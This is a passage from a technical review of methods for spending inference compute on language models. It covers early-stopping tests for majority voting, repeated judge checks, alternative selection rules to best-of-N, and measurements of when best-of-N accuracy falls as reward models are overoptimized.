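An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of observations was fixed in advance. If a system runs the test after every vote and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

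Suppose two answers are equally common, and the system declares a winner if the leader's share of the votes is significantly above half at the 5% level. If the system tests only once, after 40 votes, it declares a winner 8% of the time. This is above 5% because either answer can be the leader. If it tests after each of the 40 votes, it declares a winner about 29% of the time. If it keeps testing after every vote with no limit on the number of votes, it is certain to declare a winner eventually.

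An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) explain it as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis being tested. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, they use it to decide when a model should stop reasoning within one candidate, but the idea applies equally to votes.

The gambler starts with 1 and bets that A is more common than B. If she stakes 20% of her wealth on A each time, a vote for A multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.8. If the two answers are equally common, the game is fair and her expected wealth stays at 1 however long she plays. A large gain is therefore evidence that A is more common.

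If the hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. This is *Ville's inequality*, as stated in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026). It holds because a gambler who plans to quit on reaching c has an average wealth of at least c times her chance of getting there, and in a fair game that average can't exceed her starting wealth of 1. A system can therefore check the wealth after every vote, stop when it reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

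This guarantee takes more votes. With a 60–40 split and a 20% stake, the gambler needs about 150 votes for her wealth to reach 20, compared with 37 for Wald's test. She needs more because she has to rule out a tie, while Wald's test only has to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 40–60 one. Larger stakes don't help, because betting half her wealth on every vote would usually lose nearly all of it.

### Stopping a vote early

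The first methods for ending votes early had weaker guarantees. Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes so far to calculate the probability that the leading answer is more common than the runner-up. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, it stops when that probability reaches 95%. If all splits between the two answers are equally likely at the start, four matching answers are enough to stop. But when two answers are equally common, the first four match one time in eight. Lee and colleagues object that the method doesn't correct for checking the votes repeatedly.

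*Escape Sky-High Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposed *early-stopping self-consistency*, which draws candidates in small windows and stops when all the answers in a window agree. It reduced the average number of candidates by between 34% and 84% on six benchmarks, with almost no change in accuracy. For windows of eight, Li and colleagues put the chance of stopping on an answer that would have lost the full vote at no more than 0.2%.

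That figure is an approximation and covers only one window. An answer that appears just under half the time fills a window of eight about 0.4% of the time, and over eight windows the chance of stopping on it is about 3%. With windows of five, which Li and colleagues used on every benchmark except MATH, the chance over eight windows is about 20%. These are worst cases, and when two answers are almost tied, even a full vote often picks the rarer one.

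Lee and colleagues designed ConSol to correct for repeated looks at the votes by using Wald's test. ConSol compares the two most frequent answers and tests a tie against a very slight advantage, in which the leader has 50.01% of their combined votes. To save candidates, it accepts a 95% chance of missing such an advantage. With these settings, the upper boundary for the test's running total is only 0.00048 above zero, and each vote moves the total by 0.0002. ConSol's basic version therefore stops as soon as one answer leads by three votes.

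Stopping at a lead of three doesn't guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. The rule picks the rarer answer 23% of the time on a 60–40 split, and it names a winner even when two answers are equally likely. It works in practice because one answer usually dominates. On an 80–20 split, the error rate is 1.5%.

The table compares the three methods with a fixed vote over 40 candidates, or 64 for MATH. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, and Li and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-4.

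| Method | Model and benchmark | Fixed vote | Early stopping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopping self-consistency | GPT-4, MATH | 60.3% | 60.3% | 34% of candidates |
| Early-stopping self-consistency | GPT-4, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.3% | 80% of candidates |
| Adaptive-Consistency | o3-mini (medium effort), AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 63% of tokens |
| ConSol | o3-mini (medium effort), AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 85% of tokens |
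| Adaptive-Consistency | o3-mini (low effort), GPQA Diamond | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70% of tokens |
| ConSol | o3-mini (low effort), GPQA Diamond | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86% of tokens |

On one hard AIME problem, a variant of ConSol took 63 candidates to reach a decision. The correct answer had nine votes, and three wrong answers had six each. A fixed vote over 40 candidates could easily have picked a wrong answer.

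Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, also adjust the number of votes to the query, and their rule allows for answers the model hasn't given yet. It stops when the *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the votes support the current leader being the model's most common answer, passes a threshold. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three candidates matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of candidates, because it stops soonest on easy problems, which have short answers. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the rule finds the most common answer as the threshold and the maximum number of candidates grow without limit, but they don't give an error rate for any particular threshold.

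### CITE

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, do provide such an error rate. Their method tests whether one named answer, the target, is the model's single most common answer. The user chooses an error rate, such as 5%, and the method divides it equally among three ways of going wrong:

1. The target might be no more common than the runner-up. An e-process bets on the target against the runner-up and has to reach 60, which is 3 divided by 5%. It spreads its money over several stake sizes, because the best one depends on the unknown split.
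2. The votes might overstate the target's share. A second set of bets gives a lower limit on that share.
3. An answer that hasn't appeared yet might be more common than the target. The method calculates an upper limit on the share of any unseen answer, which is about 35% after 12 candidates and 12% after 50.

CITE certifies the target when the first e-process reaches 60 and the lower limit on the target's share is above the upper limit for unseen answers. The limit for unseen answers matters for open-ended questions, where a model can give many different answers. On one set of science problems, GPT-OSS-20B gave about 250 per problem.

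In simulations, CITE never certified an answer that wasn't the most common one. With Qwen3-30B on ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, it certified the most common answer at least 98% of the time after about 12 candidates on average. CITE needs far more candidates when answers are less concentrated. In a simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, it needed an average of 234 candidates and failed to decide within 512 7% of the time.

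The guarantee holds only if the user names the target before sampling. A system that draws 20 candidates and then tests the leader on those same 20 votes violates this condition, because it used the votes to pick the target. Ota and colleagues leave open whether their method can be extended to the observed leader without losing speed. A simple fix is to name the leader after a few candidates and test it only on new ones.

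### The most common answer can be wrong

Ota and colleagues stress that certifying an answer as the most common does not certify it as correct. If the 60% answer in the first example is wrong, a single candidate is correct 40% of the time, but stopping at a lead of 8 gives a correct answer only 3.8% of the time, and a stricter test would lower that rate further.

Komiyama and colleagues calculated how accurate voting would be with unlimited candidates. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a smaller model, would reach 73.0%. Combining the two models' votes in the best proportion would raise accuracy to 93.3%, because they make different mistakes.

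Voting can beat a learned verifier. With five candidates from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, majority voting was right 85% of the time, against 83% for the better of two judge-model methods and 80% for the three reward models tested. At least one candidate was correct 91% of the time, so a better verifier could have gained up to six points over voting.

### Checking one candidate several times

Wald's method can also test whether a single candidate is correct, using a verifier's repeated verdicts on it. Suppose a judge model accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, and its verdicts on the same candidate are independent. Each acceptance triples the odds that the candidate is correct, and each rejection divides them by seven, so one rejection cancels nearly two acceptances.

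Three acceptances multiply the odds that a candidate is correct by 27. If one candidate in ten is correct, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise only to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. Four acceptances give 90%, and five give 96%.

Checking every candidate five times would waste most of the calls on candidates that are probably wrong. Lai, Poor and colleagues (2011) solved a problem with the same structure in *Quickest Search Over Multiple Sequences*. A searcher, such as a wireless device listening for a free frequency band, wants to quickly find a good data stream among many. After each observation, the searcher can stop and choose the current stream, observe it again, or abandon it for a new one.

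The best rule is to abandon a stream as soon as its chance of being good falls below that of a new stream, and to stop when that chance reaches an upper threshold. The threshold depends on the burden of making another observation relative to the harm of a mistake. Lai and colleagues show that this rule amounts to the cumulative sum test, which engineers already used to detect sudden changes in a process.

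For the judge above, with a stopping threshold of 95%, the rule works like this:

| Verdicts so far | Chance that the candidate is correct | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Check |
| Rejected | 2% | Move on |
| Accepted | 25% | Check again |
| Accepted, then rejected | 5% | Move on |
| Accepted twice | 50% | Check again |
| Accepted twice, then rejected | 12.5% | Check again |
| Accepted five times | 96% | Submit |

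On average the system draws about 12 candidates and makes 24 judge calls, and the candidate it submits is correct 97% of the time. Checking 12 candidates five times each would take 60 calls. The first candidate to pass a single check would be correct only 25% of the time.

Lai and colleagues assume that switching to a new stream uses no extra resources. Generating a new candidate usually takes computing time, so a system should keep testing the current one somewhat longer before switching. They also assume that the searcher knows what share of the streams are good. Heydari and Tajer point out in *Quickest Search and Learning over Multiple Sequences* that the best design depends strongly on the exact share.

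For a language model, that share is the pass rate, which differs from query to query. The rule for moving on would stay the same, because it depends only on whether the verdicts so far favour a correct candidate over a wrong one, but the stopping rule would change. If the system uses a pass rate of 10% when the real rate is 1%, its accuracy in the example falls from 97% to 72%.

### When judges make the same mistakes

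All these calculations assume that each observation adds independent evidence. This is reasonable for votes, since the model generates each candidate separately from the same query. But repeated checks all examine the same candidate, and a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will often do so again.

In the extreme case, a judge always gives the same verdict on the same candidate. Three acceptances then provide no more evidence than one, and the chance that the candidate is correct is 25% instead of 75%.

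Using different judges doesn't remove the problem. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of wrong answers were accepted by six or more of the eight judges. If the judges' errors were independent, that share would be only about 15%.

Iyengar also derives when repeated checks lower precision. Suppose the system accepts a candidate if most of k calls accept it. Write T₁ and F₁ for the shares of correct and wrong candidates that pass one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ for the shares that pass the majority of k calls. For any one query, the precision of the accepted candidates, which is the ceiling on accuracy under pass-or-fail selection, falls exactly when

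Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁.

Precision falls if taking a majority vote over repeated judge calls raises the false-acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true-acceptance rate. Suppose the 30% false-acceptance rate in the example arises because the judge accepts half of the wrong answers on 60% of calls and never accepts the other half. With enough calls, the majority vote accepts every answer in the first half, so the false-acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, while the true-acceptance rate rises only from 90% to 100%. At a pass rate of 10%, precision falls from 25% to 18%.

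Iyengar compared one call with nine, each to a judge picked at random from the eight. On MATH-500, nine calls multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026. They lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, but the average ceiling barely moved. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls were mostly wasted but did little harm.

On GPQA, nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter, increased true acceptances by 7% and raised the ceiling on 86% of questions. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

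A forecast based on the judges' pooled error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points with 64 candidates, about twice the real gain, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty. A forecast based on how often judges accepted individual candidates in a labelled pilot predicted 4.6 points.

### Dividing compute between drawing and checking

A judge call can take as much computing time as generating a candidate, so every extra check leaves less time for generating more candidates. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off with verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They compared majority vote with picking the candidate with the highest average score over several checks.

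At small budgets, majority vote won. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a verifier trained for the task needed eight times as much compute to match the best result from voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. Each check could be up to twice as long as a solution. Other models and benchmarks showed the same pattern, with different multiples:

| Model and benchmark | Compute to match voting | Compute for a larger gain | Size of that gain |
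|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often too rare to win a vote. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt, so checking should become worthwhile at smaller compute budgets as verifiers improve.

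Singhi and colleagues then looked for how best to split a compute budget C between candidates and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of candidates grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per candidate as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should draw about 3.7 times as many candidates and check each one about 2.5 times as many times.

These exponents don't transfer to every verifier. A rule that Iyengar adapted from them for the judge data lost 0.05 points on MATH-500 and 1.20 on GPQA, compared with the best division of compute in hindsight. On MATH-500, always making nine calls per candidate lost 1.69 points and always making one lost 0.10. On GPQA, both fixed choices lost more than the adapted rule. Nine calls lost the most because the extra checks left too little compute for drawing candidates.

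## The case for changing the selection rule instead

Tuned budgets, thresholds and sequential tests all determine when a system stops sampling. Another response to falling accuracy is to keep sampling but change how the system picks among the candidates.

### Why another candidate shouldn't hurt

A new candidate only adds an option, because the system can still submit any of the earlier ones. Someone who knew the calibration curve, which gives the expected true value at each score rank, could submit the candidate with the highest expected value. Each new candidate would then either replace the current choice with a better one or change nothing, so the expected result could never fall. Best-of-N can get worse with the same candidates, so the harm must come from its rule of submitting the top-scoring one. Stopping early is a substitute for a better selection rule.

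Suppose a candidate's chance of being correct rises linearly from 0% at the lowest score to 80% at the 95th percentile, then falls linearly to 0% at the highest score. The best-of-N integral gives an accuracy of 16(1 − 0.95^N) / (N + 1). Picking the candidate most likely to be correct gives 0.8N / (N + 1).

| Candidates | Submit the top score | Submit the highest chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
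| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 53% |
| 6 | 61% | 69% |
| 16 | 53% | 75% |
| 64 | 24% | 79% |

Best-of-N peaks at six candidates. Stopping there avoids the later fall, but accuracy is still eight points lower than the same six candidates allow.

The argument holds even without perfect knowledge of the curve, as long as the system's estimates are right on average, so that 60% of the candidates it rates at 60% are correct. But if the system overrates some kind of candidate, it will tend to pick that kind, and more sampling can hurt again. Since systems rarely have such reliable estimates, most practical methods give the top scores less influence.

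### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a rule that draws N candidates and picks one at random, with odds that favour high scores. In the notation of Khalaf and colleagues, a candidate's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 7, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another is about twice as likely to be picked. When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-N.

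With λ fixed, adding candidates moves the output distribution towards the same ideal distribution that Best-of-Poisson approximates, so the selection doesn't keep getting stronger. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the remaining KL divergence by log(1 + C / N), where C depends on the query and on λ. If C is 100, the bound is 0.095 with 1,000 candidates and 0.049 with 2,000.

How well that limit works depends on the choice of λ. HedgeTune can find the best λ for a given N from labelled data, but if N is small, selection may be too weak to reach the peak at any λ.

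### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that exponential weights still trust extreme scores too much. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, looks for the selection rule that maximizes

expected score − β × (F − 1) / 2.

F, Mukherjee and colleagues' measure of how strongly a rule selects, is the average factor by which the rule makes the submitted answers more likely. The penalty, (F − 1) / 2, is a form of the *chi-squared divergence*. A larger β makes the rule more cautious.

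The solution gives each candidate a weight that rises in a straight line with its score above a cut-off:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − cut-off) / β, or zero if it scores below the cut-off. Choose the cut-off that makes the average weight 1.
3. Go through the candidates in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and submit the first one accepted.
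4. If none is accepted, submit a fresh candidate.

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55, so the best-scoring candidate gets seven times the weight of the next and the other two get none. With β = 0.3, the cut-off drops to 0.23, and the top three candidates get 56%, 31% and 14% of the weight.

Straight-line weights limit the damage from a rare answer with an inflated score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, they make an answer at most 11 times as likely as it was under the model. Exponential weights at the corresponding setting, λ = 10, can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

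Huang and colleagues compare their method with any target system the user might wish to match. Write C for the target's own value of F. The *coverage condition* is that C must not be too large, which means that the model already produces the target's kind of answer reasonably often. If the target always submits one of the model's correct answers, picked in proportion to how often the model writes it, C is 1 divided by the pass rate, or 50 at a pass rate of 2%. Write ε for the typical error of the scores on ordinary candidates (the root mean square). Once N is larger than about 1/β, ignoring constants and logarithms, the method's expected true value falls short of the target's by at most

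ε√C + βC + ε² / β.

The second term is the loss from caution, and the third is the loss from trusting the scores. Setting β to ε / √C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall, apart from constant factors. Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee, even with the best N. If the verifier's error shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound for InferenceTimePessimism shrinks by the same factor, but the bound for best-of-N shrinks by a factor of only about 100.

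N doesn't appear in the bound. The theorem sets a floor on performance for each β, but performance can start above that floor and may decline towards it as N grows, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The theorem is therefore weaker than their statement, in the conference summary of their paper, that "adding more compute never hurts quality".

In their experiments, the method protected against a weak verifier but lost some accuracy with a strong one. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Mistral-7B, with a budget of 8,192 candidates. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models and ARMO-RM is the largest.

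| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

For one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so Best-of-N was safe there and caution could only make the results worse.

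The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but keeps N at 8,192. Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly when best-of-N also had a well-chosen N.

### A random pick from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, *regularized best-of-N*. The system draws N candidates and submits one at random from the top N / M by score. With 64 candidates and M = 8, it picks one of the top eight.

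When N is large, this rule makes no answer more than M times as likely as it was under the model. So if the verifier misjudges one ordinary pair in a thousand, it misjudges at most M in a thousand when one answer in the pair was selected by this rule. The corresponding limit for best-of-N is N in a thousand. With M fixed, the new bound depends on N only through a 1/N term, which shrinks as N grows.

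With many candidates, a random pick from the top quarter is as likely to be correct as the first candidate to score above a fixed bar at the 75th percentile. A system that already knew where to set the bar would need only four draws on average, so the other draws serve only to locate it. Changing the selection rule and stopping early can therefore amount to the same policy.

Sriraman and Block report no experiments with the rule. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where users don't need protection against a large N.

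### Best-of-Tails

The right amount of caution may differ between queries. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses each query's scores to choose a rule between soft best-of-N and linear weights.

Their method first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then measures how closely the highest ones crowd towards 1. It uses the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes. With K set to about √N, the estimate is

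κ = average of ln((1 − score ranked K + 1) / (1 − score)) over the top K candidates.

A large κ means that many candidates score close to the maximum. The method converts κ into a number α between 1 and 2 by comparing it with a typical value for other queries, κ₀:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀).

Each candidate then gets the weight

(1 + (α − 1) × score / T)^(1 / (α − 1)),

where a smaller T means stronger selection. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they form a straight line. With T = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.9 times when α is 1.5, and 1.8 times when α is 2.

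Hsu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, MATH, questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, and a set of general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates. As candidates were added, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then got worse, while the pessimistic rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the pessimistic rule and did not get worse afterwards.

The pessimistic rule may have been easy to beat. Hsu and colleagues define it with weights proportional to the score, without the cut-off that Huang and colleagues use. If the average score is 0.5, this rule can make an answer at most twice as likely as it was under the model, however many candidates the system draws.

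Scores clustered near the maximum are also an uncertain sign of danger. At κ = 9, the model behind the method implies that about 60% of candidates score within 0.01 of the maximum. The verifier may be inflating their scores, or the query may be easy and most of the answers good. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates. At that size, it uses only the top seven scores.

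### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a novelty penalty from the reward model's score because they expect the model to be least reliable on answers unlike the ones it was trained on.

To measure novelty, they train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the language model. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they use this error as the penalty. Training requires only prompts and sampled answers, not correctness labels. Robotics and game-playing research has long used the same signal as a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

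Yu and colleagues trained the network on GSM8K answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The reward model was OASST. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
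| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, the penalty was useful but adding the reward model's score made the results worse, so the system did best when it simply submitted the most familiar answer.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer halved the wrong person's laundry and left out the required final line. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. A check that only rejected badly formatted answers might have achieved part of this improvement.

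The network also has to reproduce the reward model's representations somewhat imperfectly. Larger networks reproduced them more closely, but accuracy at 512 candidates was 78–80%, compared with 81–82% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network which reproduces unusual answers well can no longer be used to detect them. The penalty could also remove the best candidate on a problem that needs an unusual approach, because an unfamiliar answer isn't necessarily wrong.

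### A well-tuned N may already be enough

The theory behind best-of-N's rivals also offers some support for best-of-N. Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee because some targets make a few answers far more likely than the rest. When answers are either right or wrong, a target that picks among the model's correct answers raises the probability of each by the same factor. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N then matches the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. They think this explains why their method so often failed to clearly beat best-of-N.

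Sriraman and Block's worst-case result for win rate supports the same view. They also construct cases where InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, falls short of the target by many times more than picking at random from the top candidates does.

These results concern worst cases for systems that see only the scores, so they don't rule out gains for a system that knows something about the calibration curve. In the example with a peak at the 95th percentile, best-of-N reaches at most 61%, while a system that knows the curve can reach close to 80%.

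### Every rule has a setting to tune

Changing the selection rule removes the need to choose N but requires choosing another number. The next table applies four rules to the same example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The accuracies are for an unlimited number of candidates, except for best-of-N.

| Rule | Best setting | Accuracy | Setting ten times more aggressive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
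| Best-of-N | N = 6 | 61% | N = 60 | 25% |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 7 | 59% | λ = 70 | 22% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.07 | 63% | β = 0.007 | 50% |
| Random pick from the top 1 / M | M = 4 | 65% | M = 40 | 20% |

The last three rules protect against too large an N, but not against too aggressive a setting. InferenceTimePessimism tolerates an aggressive setting best, partly because its maximum boost to an answer grows only with the square root of 1 / β in this example.

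The novelty penalty also needs a suitable weight. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that giving the penalty 20% of the total weight raised accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.2% to only 72.5%, while giving it 80% raised accuracy to 81.0%. A team needs labels to choose between these weights, even though it can train the penalty without them.

These rules depend most on labels for the highest-scoring candidates, which are scarce in a random sample. If a team labels 1,000 random candidates for a query, only about ten will come from the top 1% of scores. If 20% of those top candidates are correct, an estimate of that rate from ten labels has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The team could label only the highest-scoring candidates, but it would have to do this for each query or assume that different queries have similar curves.

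This knowledge matters less when the budget is small. With six candidates, the top-scoring one comes from the top 1% only 6% of the time, compared with 47% with 64 candidates.

### Extra candidates still cost compute

Even a perfect selection rule needs a stopping rule, because each candidate takes computing time and later candidates add less. In the example, a system given the curve gains 13 points from its second candidate but only about one from its eighth.

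Some of the new rules already reduce the number of draws. InferenceTimePessimism submits the first candidate it accepts, and Huang and colleagues found that it accepted one earlier when β was larger. It first needs enough candidates to set the cut-off, however. Hsu and colleagues suggest using their estimate of κ to stop early on queries where few candidates score near the maximum, and to draw more where many do.

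A system can also apply Weitzman's stopping rule to each candidate's chance of being correct instead of its score. Suppose we deduct one percentage point of accuracy for each draw. In the example, ordinary best-of-N then achieves a net accuracy of at most 55%, with four candidates. Knowing the curve raises this to 63%, with a fixed budget of eight. Weitzman's rule raises it to 67% by stopping at the first candidate with at least a 67% chance of being correct, which takes about six draws on average. This rule accepts candidates that score between the 80th and 96th percentiles and passes over any that score higher.

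## How often accuracy falls at budgets in use

The gain from choosing the number of candidates carefully depends on how often accuracy falls at the numbers people draw. Most of the methods described so far draw between five and 64 candidates per query, though some experiments go into the thousands. In published measurements, average accuracy under best-of-N rarely falls much within the first few hundred candidates. The exceptions mostly involve weak reward models or computer programs.

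### Early measurements

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on new problems from GSM8K, the grade-school set they introduced, improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then declined. They had drawn 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and trained a verifier with 6 billion parameters to predict whether each solution's final answer was correct. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 candidates in their other tests, which gave most of the benefit.

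Results improved when the highest-scoring candidates voted on the answer. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the fall systematically. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. Gao and colleagues used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and selected answers with those. As N grew, the gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell. The gain over a single answer followed

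gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1) / N).

The constants α and β depend on the verifier, and d² is the KL divergence of best-of-N. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

The formula implies a slow decline, because d grows roughly with the square root of ln N. If the peak is at 100 candidates, drawing 1,000 loses only 8% of the peak gain, while drawing ten loses 14%. The whole gain would disappear at about 5 million candidates. The formula describes an average over prompts, though, and the decline could be much steeper on some of them.

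More training data raised the gold scores and reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. When Gao and colleagues used a larger model to write the answers, selection helped less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same N.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

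√(min{ln M, K}),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1. Once ln M is the smaller of the two, stronger selection has nothing left to gain and may do harm. By their bounds, a hundred times as much training data supports somewhere between ten and a hundred times as many candidates.

Both studies treat a second reward model's scores as the truth, but that model can share the verifier's mistakes or make its own. Studies that check answers for correctness avoid this problem.

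### Sixty-five pairings of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues counted failures in a public dataset with correctness labels. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, generated the responses, with 32 for each of about 500 prompts per task. The five tasks cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, a broad exam, instruction following and short Python exercises with extensive tests (MBPP+). Each task has scores from 13 reward models, which gives 65 pairings of reward model and task.

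For each pairing, they compared the four highest-scoring responses with all 32. In 59 pairings, the top four were correct at least as often as the average response. In the other six, the top four were correct less often. All six were on MBPP+, the coding task among the five, and involved nearly half of the reward models.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best N | Points lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
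| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Random scores would have a rank accuracy of about 50%. The four reward models below that level were also the four that lowered accuracy from the second candidate on, as the pair test from the theory predicts. Of the 65 pairings, only the one with Eurus-7B had a rise and fall in accuracy too large for sampling error to explain. The usual failure here was a reward model that couldn't judge code at all, which a labelled trial with two candidates per prompt could have revealed.

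The count depends slightly on how many responses the top includes. If it includes two, one pairing on the science questions also fails. If it includes eight, Eurus-7B narrowly passes.

The wrong programs that scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, and they more often defined the requested function, documented it and came with an explanation outside the code. They less often included examples or assertions. These are correlations, so they don't establish what caused the high reward-model scores.

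The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, the four programs Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points between its peak and 32 candidates. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote the programs, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points. The other five failing reward models also did well with some generators and badly with others. A team that switches generators can't rely on its old measurements, even if the task and the verifier stay the same.

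### Mathematics with up to 256 candidates

Thirty-two candidates may be too few to reveal a fall, so Gui and colleagues ran a second experiment with 256. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K, and four reward models scored the answers. In the normal format, where the reward model sees both question and answer, accuracy peaked before 256 candidates in seven of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset. It then fell by at most 0.7 points, and none of the falls was statistically distinguishable from zero. Somewhat larger falls are still possible, since the uncertainty interval for the smallest reward model on MATH-500 extends to a loss of 2.8 points.

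When the reward models were then given the answers without the questions, one of the eight combinations now showed a clear fall in accuracy. With Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256.

Accuracy no longer clearly fell when Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. Part of the problem was probably the unfamiliar format, in which the answer appeared as the user's message. So a reward model that works well in testing could fail if the software presents candidates to it differently.

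### What the budget caps gained

Gui and colleagues tested whether labelled data could prevent these losses by splitting each pairing's prompts in half. If the top four responses were worse than average in one half, they chose the best cap on N from that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results.

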